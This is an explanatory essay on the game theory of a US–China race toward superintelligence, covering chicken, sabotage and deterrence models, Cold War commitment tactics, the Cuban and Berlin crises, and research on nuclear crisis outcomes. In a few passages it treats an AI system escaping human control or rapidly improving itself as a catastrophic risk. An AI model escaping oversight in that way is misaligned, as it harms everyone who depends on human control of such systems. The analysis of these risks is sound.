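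None of the four worlds is a game of chicken. A chicken player races when the rival yields and yields when the rival races. In this model, any state that would pause against a racing rival would also pause against a pausing one, provided catastrophe is no better than total defeat. As in the RAND model, the reason is that only the winner's caution determines the chance of catastrophe, so when both race the risk is 15%, hardly higher than when one does. Roussel and colleagues note that a losing state might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which would change the risk.

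Other models treat the race as a series of decisions. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a preemption game, in which each state tries to move just before the other, to explain why the United States and China are speeding up despite the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate as AI advances could create conditions for cooperation.

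The AI race could therefore be a game of chicken, but only if both governments think that a second racer would add greatly to the danger and that racing alone would still be worth it.

### Two different collisions

In the racing models above, the crash is a loss of control over AI, but in the sabotage contest it is a war. Writers often combine the two. Abraham and colleagues include both in their cost c, and Katzke and Futerman count both among the dangers that make racing unattractive.

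The difference matters because the two disasters have different causes. An AI system could escape control even if both governments wanted peace, and even if only one of them was racing. A war requires one government to attack and the other to fight back, so either can still prevent it after the race has begun.

A belief that makes loss of control more likely can also make war less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders will probably neglect the danger of losing control of it, but they are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival's project.

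A government that fears catastrophe has less reason to race and more reason to stop others from racing. In the worked example, raising C from 2 to 3 removes the temptation to race alone and increases the loss from tolerating a lone racer from 0.30 to 0.45. The two governments may disagree about C, and the most dangerous combination is a racer with a low estimate of C and a rival with a high one.

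The likelihood of the second collision is disputed. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack American data centres or chip factories if it believed it could keep the conflict limited. They think the United States faces a bad outcome either way, because rivals will keep up if they can steal its research and may resort to force if they can't. A race could avoid the danger of war only if the rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the American project had got, or thought they could still win.

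Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they note that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop it. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

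### The sabotage contest as a sequence of moves

A table in which both sides choose at once is a poor description of sabotage, because a state normally sabotages a project that already exists. The contest has up to three moves:

1. One state races or holds back.
2. If it races, its rival sabotages the project or tolerates it.
3. If the rival sabotages it, the racing state retaliates or accepts the loss.

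The payoffs below are again invented. The first two rows come from the worked example with C set to 2, and the sabotage and war rows are new.

| Moves | Result | Racing state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Neither side dominates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race, tolerate | The project goes ahead | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Race, sabotage, accept | The project suffers a long delay | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Race, sabotage, retaliate | War | −3.00 | −3.00 |

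A game of this kind can be solved backward from the last move. If the first state races and its project is sabotaged, it would rather accept 0.30 than fight and get −3. The rival knows this, so it would sabotage the project and get 0.40 rather than tolerate it and get −0.30. The first state therefore does better to hold back and keep 0.50. The threat of sabotage deters it without being carried out, which is the result that supporters of MAIM hope for.

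If the rival is instead sure that the racing state would retaliate, it would tolerate the project and the race would go ahead. If it is unsure, it should sabotage only if it thinks the chance of war is below about 21%. A rival that feared catastrophe more, and set C at 4, would accept a chance of up to about 29%. The war row applies only if one side misjudges the other, or if a government chooses to fight a war that these payoffs make irrational.

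This sequence differs from the symmetric table of chicken because one state decides whether to build and its rival decides whether to attack. The rival also moves second, so it can see whether the first state is racing if its intelligence is good enough. It still has to guess how that state would respond to an attack.

Sabotage also leaves the last chance to prevent a war to the state that was attacked. In chicken, both drivers can swerve until the final moment, but a saboteur cannot undo the damage and has to hope that its victim does not retaliate. If the sabotage is secret, the victim may not know that it was attacked, which lowers the risk of war.

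The contest looks more like chicken if both governments commit before either acts. One promises to retaliate against any sabotage, and the other promises to sabotage any bid for dominance. Each would give way if it were certain that the other would not, so each wants to be the first to convince the other. If both commit and the state that promised retaliation races anyway, they go to war.

The sequence is also a simplification. Retaliation need not mean full-scale war, and a state that accepts one act of sabotage can rebuild and try again. If both countries are racing, each could be both a target and a saboteur.

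### What each reading implies for policy

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back will fail without some penalty for breaking it, and the threat of sabotage could be that penalty. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, both sides instead have a reason to be patient because they can expect years of profit from ordinary AI.

In a trust dilemma, each side needs only reassurance to cooperate, so inspections can largely replace the punishment that deters cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. Talk of an unavoidable race can undermine that reassurance. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Threats of sabotage could have the same effect if Beijing took them as proof of hostility.

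In a game of chicken, each government has a reason to look determined to race and unworried about losing control. A state that publicly admits that it fears catastrophe signals to its rival that it is likely to yield. Leaders who privately think the risk is high may therefore play it down, which makes it harder for the two sides to discover that they agree. If one side does yield, it still has an interest in its rival developing AI safely, and might even share its own safety research.

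If catastrophe is bad enough that restraint is best whatever the rival does, governments need good evidence of the danger to hold back, not a treaty or a threat. But a government that judged the danger correctly would still have to worry about a rival that misjudged it, and sabotage would be most tempting in that situation.

The sabotage contest needs different measures, such as a reliable communication channel between the two governments and the pre-announced escalation ladders that MAIM calls for. These could help prevent a war even if the race continued.

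Better safety research could make catastrophe more likely by encouraging countries to race. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could cooperate on it even if other agreements fail, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. In the worked example with C at 3, however, both sides hold back only because racing is so dangerous. If research cut the risk from 15% to 10% when one side races and from 40% to 20% when both do, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Both would race, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 20%. This counts against safety research only if governments would otherwise hold back, since the same research would halve the risk if both were going to race anyway.

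## How can a state make a dangerous threat believable?

If one state threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project and the rival threatens to retaliate, either might not want to carry out its threat when the time comes. Cold War strategists faced the same problem with nuclear threats. Thomas Schelling begins *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, by noting that nobody doubts American troops would defend California. But he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia to defend France.

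In an AI rivalry, a threat to attack a data centre on another continent is less believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own soil, just as an American promise to defend France is less believable than one to defend California. This gives the state building the AI project an advantage, unless its rival believes its own survival is at stake, as the MAIM proposal assumes.

### Giving up the option to yield

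Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can gain by having fewer choices. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later note on the book, quotes his line that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". An enemy will keep advancing if it expects an army to retreat across the bridge behind it. If the army burns the bridge, it has to fight, and the enemy must decide whether the ground is worth a battle. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, similarly moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Communist mainland. They could hardly have escaped under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

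The best-known version of the driver who throws away his steering wheel is in *On Escalation* (1965) by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, though people often credit Schelling with the image. Kahn's driver also turns up visibly drunk and wears dark glasses. Kahn saw that the trick could fail if the other driver wasn't looking or had thrown out his own wheel.

Schelling also borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, where blame falls on whoever could still have prevented a collision after the other party no longer could. When both sides dread a collision, the side that leaves this last chance to the other often has the advantage. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his men with their backs to a ravine, so the enemy had to choose between attacking and leaving. The saboteur in the last section's example gains the same advantage over its victim.

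### How much risk a side will accept

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called the kind of threat used in brinkmanship "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state might send troops into a disputed city, where a nervous officer could start a war that neither government wanted. Robert Powell notes in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* that such a threat can work even under mutual assured destruction.

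The first section found that a side with the example payoffs would concede once the risk of disaster passed about 18%. The general formula comes easily from a game that Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, presented in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). A victim either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts resistance or punishes it. In the notation of chicken, the victim gets T if it resists and escapes punishment, P if it resists and suffers punishment, and S if it complies. If q is the chance of punishment, resisting is better as long as

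(1 − q)T + qP > S

T − S > q(T − P)

q < (T − S) / (T − P)

With the example payoffs, this again gives 2/11. The numerator is what the victim would lose by giving in, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. If the crash payoff is −100 instead of −10, the limit falls to about 2%.

The same formula produced the 21% limit in the last section's sabotage example. Ellsberg stressed that the payoffs and risks are subjective, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art. The payoffs are especially subjective with AI, where two officials in the same government might disagree completely about how much the country would lose if its rival came first.

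### When neither side knows the other's limit

Powell modelled brinkmanship as a series of moves in which each side can concede or raise the risk a little. A side's resolve is the greatest risk it will run. If both sides know each other's resolve, there should be no crisis, because the less resolute side knows that it will eventually give way and so gives way at once to avoid the danger. Powell's 1988 article examined what happens when neither side knows the other's resolve.

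A small example shows why uncertainty is dangerous. Suppose that holding on for one more round adds a 5% risk of disaster, after which the side will concede if its rival has not. Let w be the chance that the rival gives way in that round, provided that there is no disaster. One more round is worthwhile if

0.95 × w × (T − S) > 0.05 × (S − P)

With the usual payoffs, w must exceed about 24%. A state that could never outlast a determined rival may therefore still hold on for a while, in case the rival is bluffing. Each round without a concession should make the state more pessimistic, since a weak rival would probably have dropped out, but by then both sides have already run a real risk.

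The more resolute side can also lose, as Powell found. A state that would lose 5 by yielding should hold out if it sees at least a 4% chance that its rival will concede in the next round. But if it wrongly believes that its rival will never concede, it should yield, even if the rival was about to do so.

An AI crisis would probably have more of the uncertainty that makes bluffing worthwhile than a border dispute, where a state's stake is at least partly visible on a map. A state's stake in AI depends on whether its leaders believe in superintelligence, how they rate the danger of losing control and how badly they think the winner would treat them. Governments can hide or misjudge all of this.

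Resolve also affects the choice of weapon. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models a state that can use more force only by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less force the challenger uses. When each increase in force adds more risk, the model predicts that severe fighting becomes less likely but minor fighting more likely. If this holds for AI, a state facing a determined AI developer would prefer covert sabotage to missiles, and the danger of a large war could make small acts of sabotage more common.

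### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. He can tie his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he backs down, such as making a public promise that voters would be angry to see him break. He can also sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. That money is gone whatever he does next, so spending it doesn't make backing down more painful and only suggests that he cares enough to spend it.

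Tying hands changes S in the formula, and a leader who would lose more by yielding will accept more risk. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

Real leaders seem more reluctant to commit themselves in advance than this result suggests. In "Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility", part of his book *Untied Hands*, Dan Reiter (2025) describes how Schelling's idea seemed to solve the problem of defending distant American allies. In the rest of the book, he argues that states usually keep their policies flexible because they fear being trapped in an unwanted war. An AI treaty that obliged a government to attack any project crossing a red line would probably meet the same reluctance, particularly if nobody could be sure when a project had crossed it.

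### Does it help to seem mad?

Kahn used the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for the idea that a side can gain by seeming, or being, unable to act reasonably. Schelling illustrated it with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives. The London police leave him alone because he carries a bomb in his coat and they believe he would set it off. Schelling also gave the gentler example of Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, who wept during meetings and was hard to threaten because he seemed not to understand Western warnings.

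Ellsberg's four ways to make a threat plausible were to bind oneself, to put up a forfeit, to make the victim unsure what would be rational, and to seem or be irrational. In another 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", he examined how Hitler used the appearance of irrationality as a strategy. Schelling doubted that the United States could copy this strategy. A government that has to appear responsible cannot also seem reckless whenever that would be useful, and he thought Americans would have to "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity".

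American attempts to use these ideas in Vietnam went badly. In a 1970 paper, *Coercive Diplomacy in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg wrote that the 1964 threats against North Vietnam and the later bombing closely resembled the models of Kahn and Schelling. Hanoi did not give in, and the war went on for another decade.

According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, President Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war, and he called this the "Madman Theory." In October 1969 he secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces for more than two weeks, and bombers armed with nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. He intended Soviet intelligence to notice and Moscow to then press Hanoi to make peace.

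In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri found no good evidence that the alert changed Soviet policy. They also found that the military had carried out some dangerous operations without knowing what the alert was for. The signal was easy to misread because it came with no public demand. The Soviet Union had also fought China along their border that year, so Moscow could have attributed American nervousness to that conflict instead. Covert sabotage would be an equally poor way to send a warning.

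Recent research gives the madman idea limited support. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. She found that the reputation generally made it harder to deter challenges, although it could help under some conditions once a crisis had begun. In earlier case studies, she argued that leaders gain most when others see them as extreme about one issue, and least when they seem erratic about everything. One likely reason is that a rival gains little by making concessions to someone who might attack anyway.

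Joshua Schwartz's survey experiments, published in 2023 as *Madman or Mad Genius?*, were somewhat more favorable to the theory. Seeming mad gave a leader a modest advantage over foreign opponents but reduced his support at home. Survey respondents are not heads of government, so the result is better evidence of the loss of domestic support than of how Beijing or Moscow would react. Together, the studies suggest that a government would gain more from convincing its rival that it will never accept foreign dominance through AI than from seeming generally unpredictable.

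### Applying these tactics to AI

A public vow never to slow down is the simplest way for a government to commit itself in an AI race. The vow works only if someone would punish the government for breaking it. Voters who fear a Chinese victory might do so, but voters who fear AI might reward the government for slowing down.

A government could instead leave the race to private firms and claim that it cannot stop them. Schelling discussed a similar tactic, in which a president who might hesitate to use nuclear weapons gives control of them to bolder local commanders. An enemy then gains little by frightening the president. The tactic would work with AI only if the firms were bolder than the government and the rival believed that the government could not stop them. A government that could close a data centre by cutting off its electricity would struggle to convince a rival of that.

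Heavy investment in AI is a weaker signal of a government's resolve than its size suggests. Companies such as Alibaba, which plans to spend $53 billion, invest because they expect to profit. Their spending would show a government's resolve only if a less determined government would have blocked it. Data centres can also serve ordinary customers, so halting the most advanced training would not waste all the money.

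Unlike Fearon's sunk costs, large data centres have a value that depends partly on what the state does next. Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, uses "reducible" for costs that a state can partly recover by following through on its threat. In his experiments, reducible costs made threats more credible even when the costs were low. But while building a large data centre shows determination, it also makes the state easier to hurt, because it gives a rival a more valuable target.

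Automated responses would come closest to throwing away the steering wheel. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." A modern version might launch cyberattacks whenever software detected sabotage at an AI company. Kahn had considered an extreme case, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy the world if the enemy crossed a line, and rejected it because nobody could control it well enough. Detecting sabotage would be harder than detecting nuclear explosions, which was all Kahn's machine had to do. A failed training run may result from sabotage or an ordinary bug, and an automatic system that misclassified a bug as sabotage would start a conflict.

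### The American refusal to slow down

In September 2026, President Donald Trump made statements that could be taken as a commitment to race. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he wrote on 14 September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. CBS News later quoted him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

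A strategist could compare these remarks to a driver in Chicken waving his detached steering wheel. If Beijing believes that no danger will make Washington slow down, it cannot win by waiting, and it might prefer to negotiate or drop out. Repeating the remarks supports this reading, since each statement makes a reversal more embarrassing.

Several facts count against reading Trump's remarks as a binding vow. He was answering American executives and voters, and he did not ask China to do anything. The Associated Press, in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), noted that stocks had slipped at the prospect of a slower build-out and that AI had become a political liability before the November elections, with many voters opposed to new data centres. A vow binds a leader only if he would lose support by breaking it, and Trump might have gained some by tightening the rules on AI.

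Trump also kept his options open. *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), another Associated Press report, quoted him as saying, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that." In a post on 14 September, he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. A government that wanted to seem unable to stop them would say the opposite. He also signed a voluntary safety accord with leading technology companies on the day he made the "stifle" remark.

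The companies were not behaving like reckless local commanders either, since Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted to slow down. Trump's adviser David Sacks told them to "go ahead" and do so without waiting for anyone's permission. Washington had left the pace largely to people more worried than the president. If the firms had slowed down, Trump's refusal to brake would have committed the United States to very little.

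Perhaps Trump did not believe that people could lose control of AI. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. If he did not believe the warnings, he was ignoring the danger, whereas a commitment tactic means accepting a danger to put pressure on a rival. Beijing might feel similar pressure either way, as Western diplomats did when they could not get through to Mossadegh. But a leader who changes his mind about the danger, perhaps after a serious accident, could suddenly drop the policy.

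This evidence doesn't rule out mixed motives, but it means Chinese officials had good reason to treat the statements as a description of current policy and less reason to treat them as a promise about what Washington would do in a crisis.

### When both sides commit

A commitment wins a game of Chicken only if the other side has not also committed. If both governments throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve when it learns that the other has done the same.

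The power to commit can leave both sides worse off. Suppose that, with the first section's example payoffs, each side decides before the game whether to bind itself to stand firm, without knowing the other's choice. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, they crash and get −10 each. If neither does, they play ordinary chicken in the third equilibrium, worth −0.1 to each side. The choice of whether to commit is itself a game of chicken, in which each side binds itself about 11% of the time. The chance of a crash rises from 1% to about 2%, and each side's average result falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

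Partial commitments have a similar effect. If both leaders make promises that raise the loss for yielding from 1 to 5, each stands firm 17% of the time instead of 10%, and they crash in almost 3% of plays.

Building a data centre or passing a law takes time, so a rival can see the commitment coming and respond before it is complete. Automated retaliation lacks this safeguard because a government can switch it on in a day. If the government also hides the system to protect its cyber weapons, the rival will not know that it has to swerve.

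## How did nuclear rivals behave in crises?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended with concessions from both sides. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took his nuclear missiles out of Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy secretly made a concession too. Because Kennedy's concession was secret, he seemed to the public to have won a game of chicken by standing firm. Documents released decades later revealed the concession and showed that soldiers and sailors could have started a war that neither leader wanted.

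### The moves in Cuba

Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to secretly send nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to offset the American lead in nuclear weapons. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and its Jupiter missiles in Turkey could reach Soviet territory. Kennedy warned publicly in September that he would not accept such missiles in Cuba, but by then they were already on their way.

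An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile launch sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Kennedy's advisers discussed bombing the sites, invading the island, blockading it, or negotiating. Bombing would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have missed some of the missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He announced it on 22 October and said he would treat any missile fired from Cuba as a Soviet attack on the United States.

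A blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it left Khrushchev what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid a clash, because he had to decide whether his ships would try to cross the line. He ordered the ships carrying weapons to turn back. Kennedy's speech made it hard for him to accept the missiles, but he put off every step he could not take back. He could still bomb or invade later, and he let a Soviet oil tanker through.

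On 26 October, Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters as well. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In Dobrynin's telegram, which AwesomeStories quotes, Robert Kennedy said that the United States would get rid of the bases, "in the extreme case" by bombing them. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

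*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) uses the theory of brinkmanship to model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. A single choice between swerving and driving on describes the crisis poorly, because each day gave both sides another chance to concede and brought another chance of something going wrong.

### Events that neither leader ordered

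The worst day of the Cuban Missile Crisis was 27 October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed to bomb any battery that did this, and several of them thought the Kremlin had escalated deliberately, but Kennedy held off. On the same day, another U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles went to escort it home.

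During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One of the submarine's officers later recalled that the exhausted captain had ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before his colleagues calmed him down, though other Soviet submariners doubted the story. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) recounts that, according to Robert Kennedy, the president's "greatest worry" had come earlier that week, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told him about the use of depth charges against Soviet submarines.

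Schelling meant dangers like these when he wrote of leaving something to chance. But a risk can put pressure on a leader only if he knows about it. Kennedy did not know about the torpedo, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. These hidden dangers made war more likely without giving either side a reason to concede.

### What each side thought the risk was

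After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk of nuclear war at no more than about one in a hundred. Both figures are personal judgments, and they are not directly comparable because a conventional war would not necessarily have become nuclear.

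Kennedy's estimate is hard to reconcile with simple brinkmanship. If the risk of war was one in three and any war would have been nuclear, the last section's formula implies that he saw yielding as at least a third as bad as nuclear war, with both compared to victory. But McNamara was telling him that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. Either the estimate was a loose one made afterward, or Kennedy expected to settle before running the full risk.

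Kennedy's conduct on 27 October supports the second explanation. Besides sending his brother to Dobrynin, he approved a fallback in which the United Nations secretary-general would publicly propose trading the Soviet missiles in Cuba for the American ones in Turkey, so that Kennedy could accept a neutral party's idea instead of a Soviet demand. He never needed this way to swerve, and nobody can be sure that he would have used it.

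Khrushchev was frightened too. Notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership on 22 October record him saying that he had wanted to protect Cuba, not start a war, and that an American attack and a Soviet response could grow into a much larger conflict. By 27 October he also had to worry about his ally, because Castro had urged him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded.

### The secret trade

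Robert Kennedy offered Dobrynin two promises in return for a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. The public one was not to invade the island. The secret one, as the Wilson Center describes it, was to take the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey in "four or five months". Khrushchev wrote on 28 October to confirm the trade, and Portside (2022) lists his letter among the declassified documents. The Kennedys decided to leave no paper trail, and Robert told Dobrynin that their conversation was enough.

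Kennedy also lied to his predecessors. He told Harry Truman "We rejected that" about the Soviet demand over Turkey, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested early in the crisis that the bases in Turkey might have to be part of a settlement. After the crisis, a magazine article that Kennedy had edited in draft quoted an official accusing Stevenson of wanting "a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938.

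Washington kept its unwritten promise to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and it removed those in Italy too. According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Turkey's defense minister complained that the withdrawal would damage confidence in the United States, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, found that almost everyone in Italy's leadership suspected a deal with Moscow. Kennedy had kept the bargain secret partly to avoid this reaction from allies.

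The Cuban missile crisis ended in a bargain on unequal terms, an outcome that the four-cell table of chicken cannot show. Khrushchev gave up much more than Kennedy did. The Jupiter missiles that Kennedy pledged to remove were so outdated that Khrushchev called the pledge "symbolic" in his memoirs, as the National Security Archive notes in its history of the Dobrynin meeting. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, working from Soviet records, also concluded that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before Dobrynin's report of the offer reached him. But Kennedy had already offered not to invade Cuba, which met Khrushchev's stated reason for sending the missiles. Castro stayed in power, and the Soviet Union kept a presence on the island.

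Most American officials denied the trade or kept quiet about it, and they did not fully acknowledge it until 1989, when Dobrynin described his meeting. For 27 years, anyone who used Cuba as evidence that firmness wins was relying on an incomplete account. According to an essay in the Cold War International History Project's Bulletin, published for the crisis's fiftieth anniversary, "political science models rushed in where angels feared to tread" when documents were missing, and McNamara came to question whether leaders can manage a crisis at all.

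### Berlin in 1961

The Berlin crisis ended with less drama because the Soviet side found a move, building the Berlin Wall, that did not cross the American red line. West Berlin was an American, British and French outpost inside communist East Germany, and East Germans were fleeing through it in huge numbers. Khrushchev had demanded since 1958 that the Western armies leave. In July 1961 Kennedy called up reserves and said he would defend the Western presence in West Berlin, access to the city, and the freedom of the people there.

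On 13 August, East Germany began to close the border and build the Berlin Wall. The wall stopped the refugees without affecting anything Kennedy had promised to defend, and he privately preferred it to a war. In October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the city, after a dispute over whether American officials had to show their papers to East German guards. The two governments talked through a private channel, and the tanks withdrew a few yards at a time, the Soviets first. Khrushchev dropped his deadline and the Western troops stayed, but the settlement left East Germans confined behind the wall.

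Khrushchev's earlier boast about automatic rockets had not made Kennedy abandon Berlin. That same month, an American official publicly revealed how far behind the Soviet missile force was. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, nonetheless see a clearer role for nuclear weapons in this dispute than in the Berlin blockade of 1948. They think Stalin ended the blockade because the Western airlift had defeated it.

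The rivals learned what the other side would fight over earlier in the Berlin crisis of 1961 than in the Cuban crisis of 1962. Berlin had been in dispute for years, and Kennedy stated his red lines three weeks before the wall went up. In Cuba, he stated them after Khrushchev had committed himself. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) argue that crises are most volatile at the beginning, before the rivals understand each other's red lines.

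### How many crises are games of chicken?

Glenn Snyder followed his 1971 article on chicken with a much larger study, since a few famous cases could mislead. *Conflict Among Nations* (Snyder and Diesing, 1977) tested bargaining theories and game theory against sixteen crises, including the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and the American alert during the 1973 Middle East war, so part of its evidence predates nuclear weapons. A team at the University at Buffalo wrote the case studies, some as long as books. Zagare (2018) reports in *The Deterrence Project*, an archive of the team's papers, that thirteen were written up in depth.

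Snyder and Diesing treated chicken as one of several games that could describe a crisis. In a lopsided one they named "Called Bluff", one side ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma and would rather fight than yield, while the other ranks them as in chicken and would rather yield than fight. Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that by yielding the first would lose 12 and the second only 1. The first side should stand firm whatever the second does, and the second should yield once it understands this, which is the only equilibrium.

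The outcome of such a crisis depends on how much each side would lose by giving way, compared with what it would lose in a war. Threats and troop movements matter because they help each government find out whether its rival would rather fight than give way, though it can still guess wrong. In 1909 Russia backed down when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and threatened Serbia. When Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia again in 1914, Russia stood firm, and the result was the First World War.

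Analysts can also easily find chicken in any crisis after it ends. If a state yields, they can say it must have feared war more than defeat, and if it fights, that it must have feared defeat more. Because this explanation fits either outcome, it is not much of a test. A better test first establishes each side's preferences from other evidence, then checks whether the predicted result occurred.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) sorts nuclear crises by whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship describes crises in which neither side would gain by going first but events could slip out of control. If leaders are firmly in control, small clashes are fairly safe. The danger is greatest when a side would gain by going first and control is weak, because a frightened government may attack before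 its rival does. Bell and Macdonald think this variety helps to explain why statistical studies of nuclear crises disagree.

### Does the stronger side win?

Two studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions about whether nuclear strength helps a state get its way. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, started from brinkmanship theory. A state with more warheads than its rival would still suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but it might suffer less, so it can accept more risk. In the example payoffs, if superiority cuts a state's loss from war from 10 to 5, the greatest risk it would run rises from 18% to 33%.

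Kroenig tested whether nuclear superiority helps states in crises, using 52 crisis dyads, each of which records how one nuclear state fared against another. His later chapter on the same question, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

The 52 dyads come from only 20 crises, and dyads from the same crisis are not independent, so the sample is effectively smaller than 52. The United States also appears often, usually with the larger arsenal, which makes it hard to separate the effect of warheads from the rest of American power. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev answered Kroenig directly in *Survivability Not Superiority*, whose title points to a different cause, whether a state's weapons could survive a first strike. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* looks at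 who starts crises instead of who wins them, and its results also count against the view that superiority brings large benefits.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that compellence works best when the threatening state could simply seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. They can destroy a territory but not occupy it, and a state that used them over a limited dispute would face severe consequences.

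Their data, which they extended in a later book, cover 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, gives the main results.

| Who made the threat | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% (10 successes) |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Nuclear states threatening a state without nuclear weapons | 16% |

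Ten successes at a rate of 20% means that nuclear states made only about 50 threats. Six more successes would have raised their rate to 32%, so these figures are weak evidence that nuclear weapons make compellence harder. They are better evidence that nuclear weapons don't make it much easier.

The two studies also measure different things. Kroenig includes only crises between nuclear states, and counts a state as successful if it achieves its basic goals, even if it demanded nothing new. Sechser and Fuhrmann include threats by and against states without nuclear weapons, but only threats that demanded change. Both results could be right, since a state could be good at protecting what it has but bad at taking more.

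The Cuban missile crisis shows how much can depend on which side is labelled the challenger. It could be the United States, which demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. It could equally be the Soviet Union, because Khrushchev had upset the existing situation by sending them, and the American success would then be a successful defence. Kyle Beardsley uses this example in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* to question whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings rest on arbitrary labels.

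### The threats nobody made

A deeper objection is that governments choose which threats to make. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and half of the demands in each group succeed. The success rates are equal, but strong states get 45% on average and weak states get 15%. Collecting more cases would not reveal this difference, because the success rate leaves out the size of the demand.

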